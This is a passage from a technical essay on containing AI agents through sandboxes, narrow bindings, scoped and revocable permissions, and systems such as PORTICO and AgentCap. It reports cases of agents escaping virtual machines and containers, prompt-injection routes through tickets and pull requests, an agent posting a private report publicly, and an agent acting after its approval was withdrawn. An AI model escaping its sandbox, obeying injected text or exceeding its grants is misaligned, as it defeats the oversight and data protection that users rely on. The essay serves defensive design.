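A container gives a group of programs its own file system, process list and network. It starts from a prepared disk image instead of the user's disk, so there is much less to hide. PAYROLL isn't in the container unless somebody copies it in or mounts it (attaches a folder from outside).

Programs in a container often have to log in somewhere, so credentials need their own protection. In the cloud version of Codex, the container first runs a setup phase to install what the project needs, with network access and any secrets the developer has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline unless the developer enables internet access. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the real credential away from the agent. The version-control program Git logs in to a proxy with a separate, narrow credential. The proxy checks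 the operation, including whether it pushes to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token. Anthropic's agent can therefore use the token for approved operations without seeing it, whereas OpenAI's agent can't use the secrets.

Containers start more slowly than isolates. Varda and colleagues say a container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and uses hundreds of megabytes of memory. They see a security risk in this because developers avoid the delay by keeping containers running and may reuse one for several tasks, so a later task can find data left by an earlier one.

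A virtual machine goes further by running a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on a computer simulated by software called a hypervisor. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork gives the virtual machine the folder the user selected and a settings folder, but not the user's other files. The user can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Credentials stay in the keychain on the user's computer. The virtual machine gets a token for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

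Anthropic chose this design because it didn't expect office workers to judge a shell command in an approval prompt. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. In Claude Code, an outside process decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox, and a tired user or a persuasive injected prompt can get that process to skip it.

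In the strict version, the agent failed whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so it couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside, which it considers a minimal loss of security. It also moved out local MCP servers, the programs that connect the agent to tools on the user's machine, because some of them have to talk to other local programs. Moving the loop seems defensible, since the risky code still runs inside. Moving the servers adds a route that the folder settings don't govern. A local server can have whatever access its user has, so an administrator who enables one is granting access beyond what the folder settings allow.

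The isolation also prevented the companies' own security software from inspecting activity inside the virtual machine, which appears to that software as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program can calculate and use its own block of memory, but for anything else it has to call functions that the host supplies. WASI, a standard set of such functions, includes one for opening files, which requires a reference to a folder the host has already opened. The program can't start from the root of the disk, and the runtime that executes it rejects paths that lead out of the folder.

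Of the designs for files, these pre-opened folders are the most similar to bindings, because the same reference names the folder and permits its use. Programs written in C or Rust can use these folders if they are first compiled for WebAssembly. Many development tools can't run this way without changes, because they start other programs and WASI has no standard function for that.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source agents. One of them, IronClaw, runs tools in a WebAssembly runtime, where they can reach only the agent's workspace and a list of approved web addresses. This restriction doesn't cover tools that IronClaw reaches through an MCP server. Pirch and colleagues conclude that a sandbox works only if every relevant action passes through it, and that a tool with an unrestricted shell or an unfiltered connection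 defeats it. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for an existing agent, avoids most of these gaps by putting the whole agent in a sandbox.

### Letting the database decide

Mounting a folder doesn't help when TICKETS and PAYROLL are tables on the same database server. The server itself can separate them, however. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator could write:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_82 LOGIN;
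GRANT SELECT ON tickets TO support_82;

ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_customer ON tickets
  FOR SELECT TO support_82
  USING (customer = '82');
```

The first two statements create an account, which PostgreSQL calls a role, and let it read one table. A new role can't read other people's tables until someone grants it the right, so PAYROLL needs no rule. The last two statements turn on row-level security, which here adds a condition to everything the role reads from the table, so it sees only customer 82's tickets. The role can find out from the server's catalogue that the "payroll" table exists, but it can't read the contents.

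PostgreSQL works out which tables a query uses before it checks permissions, so the query's wording doesn't matter. A filter that blocks the word PAYROLL, by contrast, fails when a query reaches the table under another name. PostgreSQL's permissions are an access control list, since the rights belong to a named account, but they can serve as a binding if the host creates a role for each customer and connects the agent's code only with that role.

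Three details of PostgreSQL can undo the arrangement:

- Many applications use one role for all customers and keep the current customer's number in a session setting, which the policy then reads. Any session can change such a setting. That is acceptable when the company's code writes every query, but not when the agent writes its own.
- Row policies don't apply to administrators or, by default, to the table's owner. A host that connects as the owner gets every row.
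- Every role can run a newly created function unless someone withdraws that right, and a developer can mark a function to run with its owner's permissions. If such a function reads salaries, it is a confused deputy waiting for `support_82` to call it.

Separate databases, the more thorough fix for the shared key-value store, also remove the need for policies here. In *Project Think*, Cloudflare's announcement of a toolkit for long-running agents, Pai and Reznykova describe giving each agent and sub-agent its own database. This suits data that the agent itself creates, such as its notes and conversations. The company's tickets already exist elsewhere, so someone still has to either copy them in and keep the copy current or give the agent a binding to the original.

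### The designs side by side

| | What it isolates | How the agent gets a store | Outbound access by default | Where credentials sit | What an attacker must break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate with bindings | One program in a JavaScript engine | The host passes a binding | The host's own access, unless the host blocks it | With the host | V8 and Cloudflare's outer layers, or a careless wrapper |
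| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code, Codex) | One command and whatever it starts | A list of folders, with most reads open by default | None until the user allows it | In the user's files and environment | The machine's kernel, or a program outside that trusts the agent's files |
| Container | A group of programs with its own file system | A mounted or copied folder | Usually open; off in Codex's cloud once the agent starts | Behind a proxy, or gone before the agent starts | The machine's kernel, or a mistake in the container's settings |
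| Virtual machine (Cowork) | A complete operating system | A mounted folder | Approved addresses only | In the user's keychain, with a session token inside | The hypervisor and its simulated devices, or a folder share that is too wide |
| WebAssembly | One compiled program | A folder that the host opens in advance | None unless the host supplies it | With the host | The runtime, or a function that the host supplied |
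| Database role | One login | Rights to tables and rows | Not covered | The login is the credential | The server's permission checks, or a function with wider rights |
| One database per agent | One agent's stored data | The host opens that agent's database | Not covered | With the host | The runtime that keeps the databases apart |

The mechanisms in the last two rows aren't enough by themselves. A database role limits what a query returns but not what the agent's code does with the result, so the code still needs a sandbox.

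### A function or a filter

Containers and virtual machines usually control outbound access by filtering network traffic. Varda and colleagues find a narrow wrapper easier to get right than a filter, as the support agent example illustrates.

Suppose the company's ticket service has a web interface, and a filter should allow only what `read("4711")` allows. A rule that accepts every address beginning with "/tickets/" may allow too much. The service might also accept a parameter that adds related records to the answer, or a header that switches to another customer's account, and one of the addresses under "/tickets/" might export everything. The filter's author has to know about all of these, including any that the service's developers add later. The author of a wrapper can ignore them, because the wrapper builds the request itself and takes only the ticket number from the sandbox.

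A filter that checks only a connection's destination inspects even less, so it can't detect what the agent's code does there. Apache Magpie's proxy reads the server name that a program sends at the start of an encrypted connection. According to its documentation, traffic to an approved content delivery network can still end up elsewhere. OpenAI calls its check of the address a domain name resolves to "best-effort" and recommends an additional lower-level control if attackers might manipulate DNS.

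*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in how Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service for running code in isolation, handled digital certificates. The flaw let code send data to destinations outside the allowlist. AIR sells security for agents, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but the report fits Anthropic's experience. Anthropic found the standard isolation software in its products dependable, while an allowlist proxy it had written itself let data out through an approved address.

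A filter can come close to a binding if it accepts one kind of request, extracts the ticket number and discards the rest, since it is then effectively a wrapper. Varda and colleagues also accept that filtering makes sense when the agent uses an existing library that expects a web interface, or a well-known service that was covered in the model's training data.

With bindings, somebody has to write a wrapper for each resource, review it, and update it when the service changes. The support agent needs only one short class, but an office assistant with mail, calendars, documents and a dozen internal services could need hundreds of methods. Cloudflare's pattern of one function that can call a service's whole interface saves that work, but it makes the binding harder to check because the binding is no longer narrow.

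An isolate also has no ordinary shell or toolchain. Varda and colleagues call the need to write JavaScript "the only catch" compared with containers and argue that it hardly matters, since models write every major language well. The argument is convincing for new code, but it doesn't help an agent that has to run existing code, such as a company's test suite or a compiler. Dynamic Workers can run Python and WebAssembly, although small snippets load more slowly that way. They can't replace a complete Linux machine, for which Cloudflare offers containers.

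### Five tiers of access

Project Think combines the two approaches. Pai and Reznykova arrange an agent's working environments as a ladder, on which each step adds to the one below:

| Tier | What the agent gets | What this adds to its reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lasting store of files to read, edit and search | Its own files |
| 1 | JavaScript in an isolate with no network | Whatever the bindings allow |
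| 2 | Packages from npm, the public JavaScript library | Other people's code, running with the same bindings |
| 3 | A browser without a screen | Web pages, and a way to send data to them |
| 4 | A full sandbox with Git, compilers and test tools | Ordinary programs, and any network access they need |

An agent is meant to be useful already at tier 0, and the user adds the rest as needed. A support agent that drafts replies from tickets could stay at tier 1. An agent that fixes the ticket software needs tier 4, because it has to run the tests.

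Access grows unevenly across the tiers. Through tier 2, the agent has only the access somebody gave it. A malicious package could misuse the binding to TICKETS, but it has no other route to data. Tier 3 changes this because a browser must load pages written by strangers to be useful. From that tier on, the developer needs the kind of filter that bindings were meant to avoid. Tier 4 also copies files to and from the agent's tier 0 store, so if a compromised program changes a file in the full sandbox, the changed file can return to the lower tiers.

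The ladder limits access only if the developer leaves out the upper tiers. In Pai and Reznykova's example of a complete agent, one function gives the model code execution, the browser and the full sandbox together. The model chooses which tier to use, and a hostile ticket can influence that choice. The agent therefore has tier 4 exposure even when it is only editing a file.

### How hard it is to break out

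No accepted measure ranks these designs. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a public scheme from March 2026 that scores seven parts of a sandbox separately, including isolation, files, network and credentials. The scheme's scale of strength runs from no enforcement, through limits a program can ignore, limits imposed by software and limits the kernel makes irreversible, to structural limits. The author sells in this market, but separate scores make sense because a single grade would hide weaknesses. For example, a virtual machine with open internet access would score well on isolation and badly on the network.

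Isolates have the weakest wall of the three main designs. Besides V8's more frequent flaws, an isolate offers an attacker more to work on than a virtual machine does, as Varda and colleagues acknowledge. Google's Chrome browser, which uses the same engine, adds strict separation between operating-system processes for this reason. Cloudflare can't rely on that for Dynamic Workers, which usually run on the same machine as the host and often in the same thread. It describes several other layers:

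- It installs security fixes for V8 within hours, which it says is faster than Chrome.
- It puts a second sandbox around the engine and separates customers according to how risky they appear.
- It uses a processor feature called memory protection keys, with which the hardware can block code from touching memory that belongs to something else.
- It has developed defences against Spectre, a family of processor flaws through which one program can infer another's data from small differences in timing.
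- It scans code for malicious patterns and blocks it or isolates it further.

These measures are sensible, and Cloudflare's nearly ten years of running strangers' code is some reason to trust them. But Cloudflare published the list without test results, so customers can't tell how much protection each layer adds.

Containers don't depend on V8, but they share the kernel of the machine they run on, a large program that handles many kinds of requests. One flaw in it can compromise every container on the machine. Anthropic reduces this risk for code that runs in its chat product by using gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests itself instead of passing them to the real kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found that language models could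 exploit known weaknesses in containers. But the models discovered no new flaws and solved none of the kernel-level tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

That limit lasted about five months. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and asked it to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally uses as a sandbox. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that it escaped three times. He updated the software further after each of the first two escapes, and the third time the model found flaws that nobody had reported. It worked for hours with little guidance, and Dinaburg mainly restarted the machine when it froze.

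This result comes from one tester with one machine, and he had asked the agent to escape. The virtual machine also let the agent download, build and debug software, which a support agent's sandbox need not allow. A sandbox that has no network and stops after 30 seconds gives an agent little chance to spend hours on trial and error. It gives less protection against an attacker who develops the escape program elsewhere and hides it in a ticket. Dinaburg still seems right to conclude that an ordinary virtual machine can no longer be assumed to hold a sufficiently capable agent.

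The type of virtual machine matters too. Firecracker, which Amazon developed, simulates only a few devices, so an attacker has fewer places to look for a flaw. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment in tests with the same model, though vulnerabilities remained. It recommends fast patching and virtual machines that expose as little software as possible.

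An attacker can sometimes escape a virtual machine without defeating the hypervisor. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for Cowork and notes that only two operate outside the virtual machine's own kernel. The other four fail once an attacker controls that kernel. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that in July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that the agent could leave its virtual machine on a Mac and read files elsewhere on the computer, including login keys.

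TechRadar reports that Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, and that people who still run it locally have to tighten the settings themselves. In the cloud, an agent that escaped its sandbox would no longer be on the user's Mac, so Anthropic becomes mainly responsible for containing it.

The security company Armadin separately reported a way to escape Cowork's sandbox on Windows. Anthropic rejected the report because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). That reason is fair if the worry is a hostile document, because someone who can already run programs on the computer has less need of the agent. It is less reassuring for a company that relies on the sandbox to hold even when other software on the machine is compromised.

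An agent can sometimes get around its sandbox through output that a program outside the sandbox reads. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on research into this problem in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*. A coding agent has to write files in the project, and the developer's editor and build tools later open those files with the developer's full access. If one of these tools runs instructions it finds in a file, the agent's text runs as a program outside the sandbox. Zed warns its users about this and advises them to review changes before using them. Both Zed and Codex make Git's own data in a project read-only, which closes one such route. The support agent is less exposed because its output is a draft for a person to read, provided that no program outside the sandbox treats the draft as instructions.

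Any of these sandboxes may fail, so it also matters what escaped code could reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to use isolated computing such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users or tasks that must not share data. In the TICKETS example, code that escaped from its isolate might reach the host, whose `COMPANY_DB` binding gives access to the salaries as well as the tickets. The company can reduce this risk without changing the sandbox by having the host connect to the database with a role that can read only the ticket table. An attacker who took over the host would then still have no login for PAYROLL.

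## Who chooses the bindings, and when are they withdrawn?

A database role that can read only the ticket table protects the salaries because somebody chose it with care. The sandbox can't check whether a grant is correct, so it enforces mistaken grants just as reliably.

A developer can choose the bindings before deployment, or the user can choose them when a task begins. A program can also derive them from the task, or the agent can ask for more access as it works. These arrangements differ in who or what an attacker has to deceive, and in what happens when the task requires more access than expected.

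### Choosing before the agent starts

An attacker has the least influence over bindings that a developer fixes in advance, because the developer chooses them before any hostile text arrives. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers supplied a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model could not write or extend it.

Developers usually err by including too much, because someone who can't foresee every task is tempted to include whatever any of them might need. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream agent systems grant access once per session and offer the model every tool of every connected server. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, where an agent with one older type of access token can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access.

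*Unlock Agent Autonomy* (Jain, 2026) describes a mild accident of this kind. An agent run by Tushar Jain, who heads engineering at the container company Docker, checked a code repository every night and emailed him a private report. After several weeks, it posted the report in the repository as a pull request, which programmers use to propose changes to each other. Nobody had attacked the agent. It only needed to read the repository, but it also had permission to write to it.

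If a task needs more data than the developer provided, the agent fails or returns partial work. A support agent without billing records can't explain a late refund until somebody changes the host's code to provide them. These failures are safe, but each one gives the developer a reason to grant more access next time.

Users know their task better than the developer, but they often know less about the resources. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list what is off-limits. The permissions they can grant are also coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) discusses OAuth, the standard behind many screens that ask whether an app may access an account. An OAuth permission can let an agent make transfers, but it doesn't restrict the agent to sending $100 to Bob. Even with a $500 limit, an agent that should pay $100 could pay $499.

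When a task needs more access, the user has to decide again. An attacker can deceive the user at this point, because the agent's explanation of why it needs something may come from a hostile document. Repeated decisions also cause approval fatigue, so many products remember the user's answer. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight coding agents and found that approvals can remain in force in later tasks. They also found that matching approvals more narrowly reduces the resulting misuse, but only per-task approval ends it.

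### Working out the grant from the task

Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody has time to set them for each piece of work. A program could set them for each of an agent's tasks, because those tasks arrive as text. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this idea with 600 tasks from an invented company, each labelled with which of fifteen permissions it required. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

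The model granted an unnecessary permission on 23% of the test tasks and withheld a necessary one on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission on only 11% but granted an unnecessary one on 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and neither model met this target at any setting.

Deriving permissions still removed a lot of access. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions cut risk-weighted exposure by 27.9% compared with granting all fifteen. Adding the small model raised the reduction to 84.4%. However, these figures also count permissions that the system wrongly withheld.

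The list has a single permission for reading databases, and that permission accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants at the recommended settings. Even a perfect prediction from that list couldn't distinguish TICKETS from PAYROLL, so a developer would still have to connect the permission to a narrow binding.

Here the attacker targets the task description, and Noyan concedes that the model will grant too much if someone has tampered with it. For the support agent, the host should therefore derive the bindings from the company's instruction, "draft a reply to ticket 4711", and leave out the text of the complaint, which would let the customer influence the request for permissions.

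*PRISM* runs tasks repeatedly in a resettable sandbox, learns which tools they need, and groups the tools into roles. A second program then picks a role based only on the task description. Tasks succeeded 78.2% of the time, and a compromised agent's reach fell from 100% of the available access to 15.9%.

Asking the agent's own model to write the permissions doesn't avoid the trade-off. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites the AuthBench benchmark, in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and added unnecessary ones.

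### Letting the agent ask for more

An agent can start with few bindings and request more as it needs them. If it already has broad access, it will ask for permission only if the model chooses to. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask for permission less often when acting than their own judgements of the same situations would suggest. If a binding is missing, the agent cannot access the data without requesting it.

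The attacker now has to deceive whoever or whatever decides on the request. The agent's stated reason is weak evidence because it may have come from a hostile ticket. A safer host lets the agent select only from grants that a person wrote beforehand. For example, the support agent might be able to request the billing records of the customer it is answering, but it couldn't obtain PAYROLL, whatever reason it gave, unless one of those grants included it.

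This works for needs that somebody foresaw. For anything else, the host must refuse or involve a person.

### An investigation in Slack

Jain gives an example in which nobody can foresee the whole task. An agent investigates why a service has become slow. It reads the service's logs, then those of another service, then recent code changes on GitHub. Finally, it requests access to Slack, a workplace chat service, to check whether engineers have discussed the problem. Each request is reasonable, but if the host grants them all in the same sandbox, the agent has access to the logs, the code and the conversations at once.

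Read-only access to all of Slack would prevent the agent from posting but expose conversations about salaries, illness and customers. Access to only the incident's own channel would expose much less, but the agent would miss a message in a team channel where an engineer mentioned the cause an hour before anyone declared an incident.

Jain proposes a search tool made for this task, which returns only conversations about the incident. Its central method might look like this:

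```js
async search(words) {
  const { channel, incident, from, until } = this.ctx.props;
  const found = await this.env.SLACK.search(words, { from, until });
  return found.filter(m =>
    m.channel === channel || m.text.includes(incident));
}
```

The agent chooses the search words, but the host fixes the channel, the incident number and the period in hidden properties. A search for "salary" therefore returns only messages that are in the incident channel or mention the incident.

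The tool needs its own argument for why it is correct, and this version has a mistake. A filter for "INC-42" also accepts messages about "INC-421", because the longer number contains the shorter one. An exact comparison fixes that, but it still misses the engineer's early message, which has no incident number.

Adding the name of the slow service to the filter would find that message, along with everything else people said about the service that day. A language model could judge relevance instead, but then a misleading message could influence what the tool returns. Someone has to decide how many irrelevant messages to accept in order to find the relevant ones. If a model writes the tool during the incident, reviewers also have little time to check it.

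Jain would put the Slack search in a separate sandbox so that the main agent's access doesn't grow. Docker has an early prototype that does this for GitHub. The main agent describes what it needs, the host compares the request with the user's task, and a new sandbox with GitHub access does the work and returns the result. Jain says that judging such requests is hard and not fully solved. He gives an example of a request that should be refused, in which text in a pull request tells the agent to send its contents to a public website, but he didn't demonstrate the refusal.

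### Permissions on parts of a calendar or a page

The search tool serves one investigation, whereas *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) offers a general way to express narrow permissions, for agents that call services directly and for agents that use websites through a browser. It assumes that the agent and its model may be faulty or hostile, and that the framework, the applications and the user who grants the permissions can be trusted.

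In AC4A, each application arranges its resources as a tree, so a calendar might be divided into years, then months, then days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as reading or creating, and access to a month includes all its days. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application determines which permissions the call requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent holds from those required and allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent with permission to read only June tries to read June and July, AC4A refuses the call because the permission for July is missing.

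The permission check depends on that function, and the paper's calendar example gets it wrong. The agent supplies a start time and a duration, but the function takes every date in the requirement from the start time. A six-month request beginning on 30 June therefore requires access to June only, yet it could let the agent read the calendar into December. The function should require access to every month the request covers. Sharma and Grossman warn that AC4A can't detect such errors because it has no independent information about what a call reads.

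On websites, a configuration file maps parts of each page to the same permissions, and AC4A hides the forbidden parts before the agent sees the page. Anything the file doesn't mention stays visible, which is the reverse of how bindings work. If a site adds a panel with private data, the agent can see it until someone updates the file. Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining these mappings the most significant practical limitation.

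Two demonstrations tested AC4A, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model. In one, the agent could play tic-tac-toe freely but needed permission to see or delete past games. In the other, it booked a flight using Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Permission to read the calendar for June did not let it read July or add an event. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user allowed that particular booking, and it needed a separate permission to read the credit card.

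Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand. They don't report an attack success rate, a task completion rate, a comparison with another system or any measurement of delay. The demonstrations show that one set of permissions can govern both kinds of agent, but not how often it would interfere with ordinary work.

Permissions in AC4A last until the user removes them. If a user allows the agent to change one event, the agent can later delete another event on the same day. Removing a permission may not end the access. If the agent has permission to read October and also the whole year, it can still read October after the user removes the October permission.

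### Taking a binding back

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found only a few works that deal directly with permissions. These works offer ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them while an agent runs.

The simplest way to withdraw a binding is to give it an expiry time. The host then doesn't have to revoke it, but does have to estimate how long the task will take. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, a token can outlive the task or expire in the middle of it. If a reply takes two minutes and the grant lasts ten, an attacker can use a hostile ticket to exploit the remaining eight.

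A host can withdraw access at any moment if the agent holds a reference to an intermediary instead of the resource itself. Miller, Yee and Shapiro used such an intermediary to answer the common claim that nobody can revoke a capability. The `Tickets` class already stands between the agent and the database, so it needs only a small change:

```js
async read(ticketId) {
  return await this.env.COMPANY_DB
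    .prepare(`SELECT t.body
              FROM tickets t JOIN grants g ON g.customer = t.customer
              WHERE t.id = ? AND g.id = ?
                AND g.open = 1 AND g.expires > unixepoch()`)
    .bind(ticketId, this.ctx.props.grant)
    .first();
}
```

The hidden properties now contain a grant number, and a table called `grants` records the grant's customer, its expiry time and whether it is still open. The host withdraws access by setting `open` to 0. The agent's code still has TICKETS, but the next call finds nothing.

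The host checks the grant and reads the data in one query so that the check happens at the moment of the read. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release, loses its approval, and releases the software anyway because the last check came too early. It argues for checking authority when the action takes effect. This is harder with an email or a payment, because somebody may withdraw the grant after the host has checked it but before the outside service acts.

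The host can also discard the sandbox after each task and create a new one with new bindings for the next. This leaves no old grants to track down and adds little overhead when the sandboxes are isolates, but the host has to know where one task ends and the next begins.

None of these methods can take back data that the agent has already read. The text of a ticket may be in the model's context, the agent's notes, a draft reply or an email sent outside the company. Withdrawing the TICKETS binding stops the agent from reading more tickets but leaves those copies in place. A new sandbox doesn't help if the host continues the same conversation with the model. If the data included a password, the agent may still be able to use it, so the company has to change the password as well.

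### Access that outlives its need

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws access from coding agents during a task. An attacker may influence the agent through files, documentation, tool descriptions or misleading results, so PORTICO treats everything the model writes as an untrusted request. It relies on the sandbox being secure and on every action passing through its checks.

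Before the task, someone writes a contract listing what the agent has at the start, what it may request, what is always forbidden and when temporary access ends. In the paper's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It can edit one source file and run its tests, and it may request a second source file. A file of packaging notes is forbidden.

When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO gives it a handle, a reference that works only for that task, file and type of access. After the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle, so any later attempt to use it fails, and removes it from the options the model sees. The model can't prolong its access by claiming it is still working, because PORTICO relies only on trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself.

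The main experiments tested an open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on 17 scenarios with tempting forbidden resources, 37 coding tasks that often needed extra access, and 14 legitimate tasks surrounded by hostile or misleading text. Santos-Grueiro ran each scenario and task five times and compared PORTICO with full access, a fixed allowlist and an ordinary sandbox.

| | Full access | Allowlist | Ordinary sandbox | PORTICO without requests | PORTICO |
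|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting resources: runs with a violation | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Extra access needed: tasks completed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Hostile text: runs with a violation | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Hostile text: tasks completed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |

As the second row shows, the agent completed 21% of the tasks with only its initial access and 87% when it could request more. With requests, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under the allowlist. Each grant also adds one model turn, because the agent receives the handle first and uses it in the next step.

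PORTICO's zero violations are less impressive than they look, because the contract it enforces also defines what counts as a violation. A working monitor should score zero even if the contract is wrong. Santos-Grueiro also didn't measure how much work the contracts take to write.

To test withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that made the same grants but never cancelled them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the temporary file again, the copy allowed it every time and PORTICO never did. The result was the same in six further cases with a live model, which involved file writes, changes to version-control data and network connections. This confirms that cancellation works, but the tests prompted the late attempts, so they don't measure how often an agent would make one in practice.

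In a test on eight real Python projects, all the systems, including the one with full access, completed all 14 tasks without a violation. In a supplementary set of runs, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while the version that kept its grants succeeded in all 42. Some contracts had ended access too early and given the agent no way to regain it.

### Seven conditions for one call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, make access still shorter. Under AgentCap, the agent needs a signed token for each tool call, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call on. Attackers may control documents, tool results and messages from other agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao trust the gateway, the signing keys and the policy, which a person writes in advance. AgentCap issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

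1. The agent is not "sandboxed".
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.
4. The policy permits the purpose that the agent declares.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds any tokens that this one depends on.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

AgentCap uses "sandboxed" to mean a status it gives an agent whose trust score has fallen too low, not an isolated environment for code. This status cancels all the agent's tokens and bars new ones.

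By default, the score starts at 0.8 and each anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, so three anomalies lower it to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second anomaly and is sandboxed after the third. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also recommends that access last only while an agent meets measures of trust.

The default settings penalize honest mistakes heavily. A refused request counts as an anomaly, and each normal result closes only 1% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so after one refusal at the start, an agent would need 79 normal results before it could pay a bill. An attacker could also lock the agent out by getting it to make three forbidden requests, which would protect the data but stop the agent's work.

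The declared purpose offers little protection because a hijacked model can supply any purpose on the list. Checking where arguments come from offers more. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and a hostile document contains a different recipient, the payment fails because that recipient appears only in untrusted text.

The rule on combinations can stop an agent from holding both access to sensitive data and a way to send messages. It works only if expired tokens still count. Otherwise an agent could read the salaries, wait 30 seconds for that token to expire, and then obtain the token for sending mail. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also provide a program that checks a policy before use. In a customer-service policy, it found a permission that no agent could obtain because two rules contradicted each other.

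The AgentCap evaluation used two collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo (949 cases) and InjecAgent (1,054 cases). The last column shows how far completion fell on tasks without an attack.

| Test and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with | Loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
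| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks targeted only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't protect. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields that it failed to mark as untrusted. Each check added less than 0.2 milliseconds.

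AgentCap also did better than Progent, an earlier system that restricts tool calls. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents completed 74.9% of tasks under attack with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent. But the model wrote Progent's policies during the test, while people had written AgentCap's after reading the tool descriptions and the users' tasks. Better policies may therefore explain part of AgentCap's advantage, and a company whose agents receive unfamiliar tasks couldn't prepare them as well. Each result also comes from a single run.

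### Where a person still has to decide

Some requests aren't covered by any rule. If the agent investigating the slow service asks for access to email for no clear reason, Jain would have the host refuse or ask a person. PORTICO likewise blocks commands it can't classify unless someone approves them, and a person can reopen access that it has closed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends human confirmation for actions with serious consequences. For example, a company may want someone to review a large refund even if a binding allows the support agent to issue it.

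AC4A has four ways of handling a refusal. The agent can ask the user for permission, look for a way around the problem, or have a model draft the missing permission for the user to confirm. In the fourth, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, the model grants the permission itself. They call this "not secure at all" apart from the record it leaves. Drafting is safer, but the user still has to read the draft because hostile text may influence it.

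These prompts can be much rarer than prompts for every command, because one answer can cover a whole task. They have to stay rare, or approval fatigue will return. In each prompt, the host should state the exact resource, the duration and the user's original task, and keep the agent's explanation separate. A user who asked for a reply about a late parcel can then see that the agent is requesting the salary records, even if its reason sounds plausible.

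## Can an agent leak data from a store it is allowed to read?

An agent can leak data from a store it is allowed to read. Suppose a user approves access to the billing records so that the agent can answer a question about a late refund. The binding lets the agent's code read the records but doesn't limit what the code does with them. If the code can also post to a public bug tracker, it can publish the records there using only bindings the host intentionally provided.

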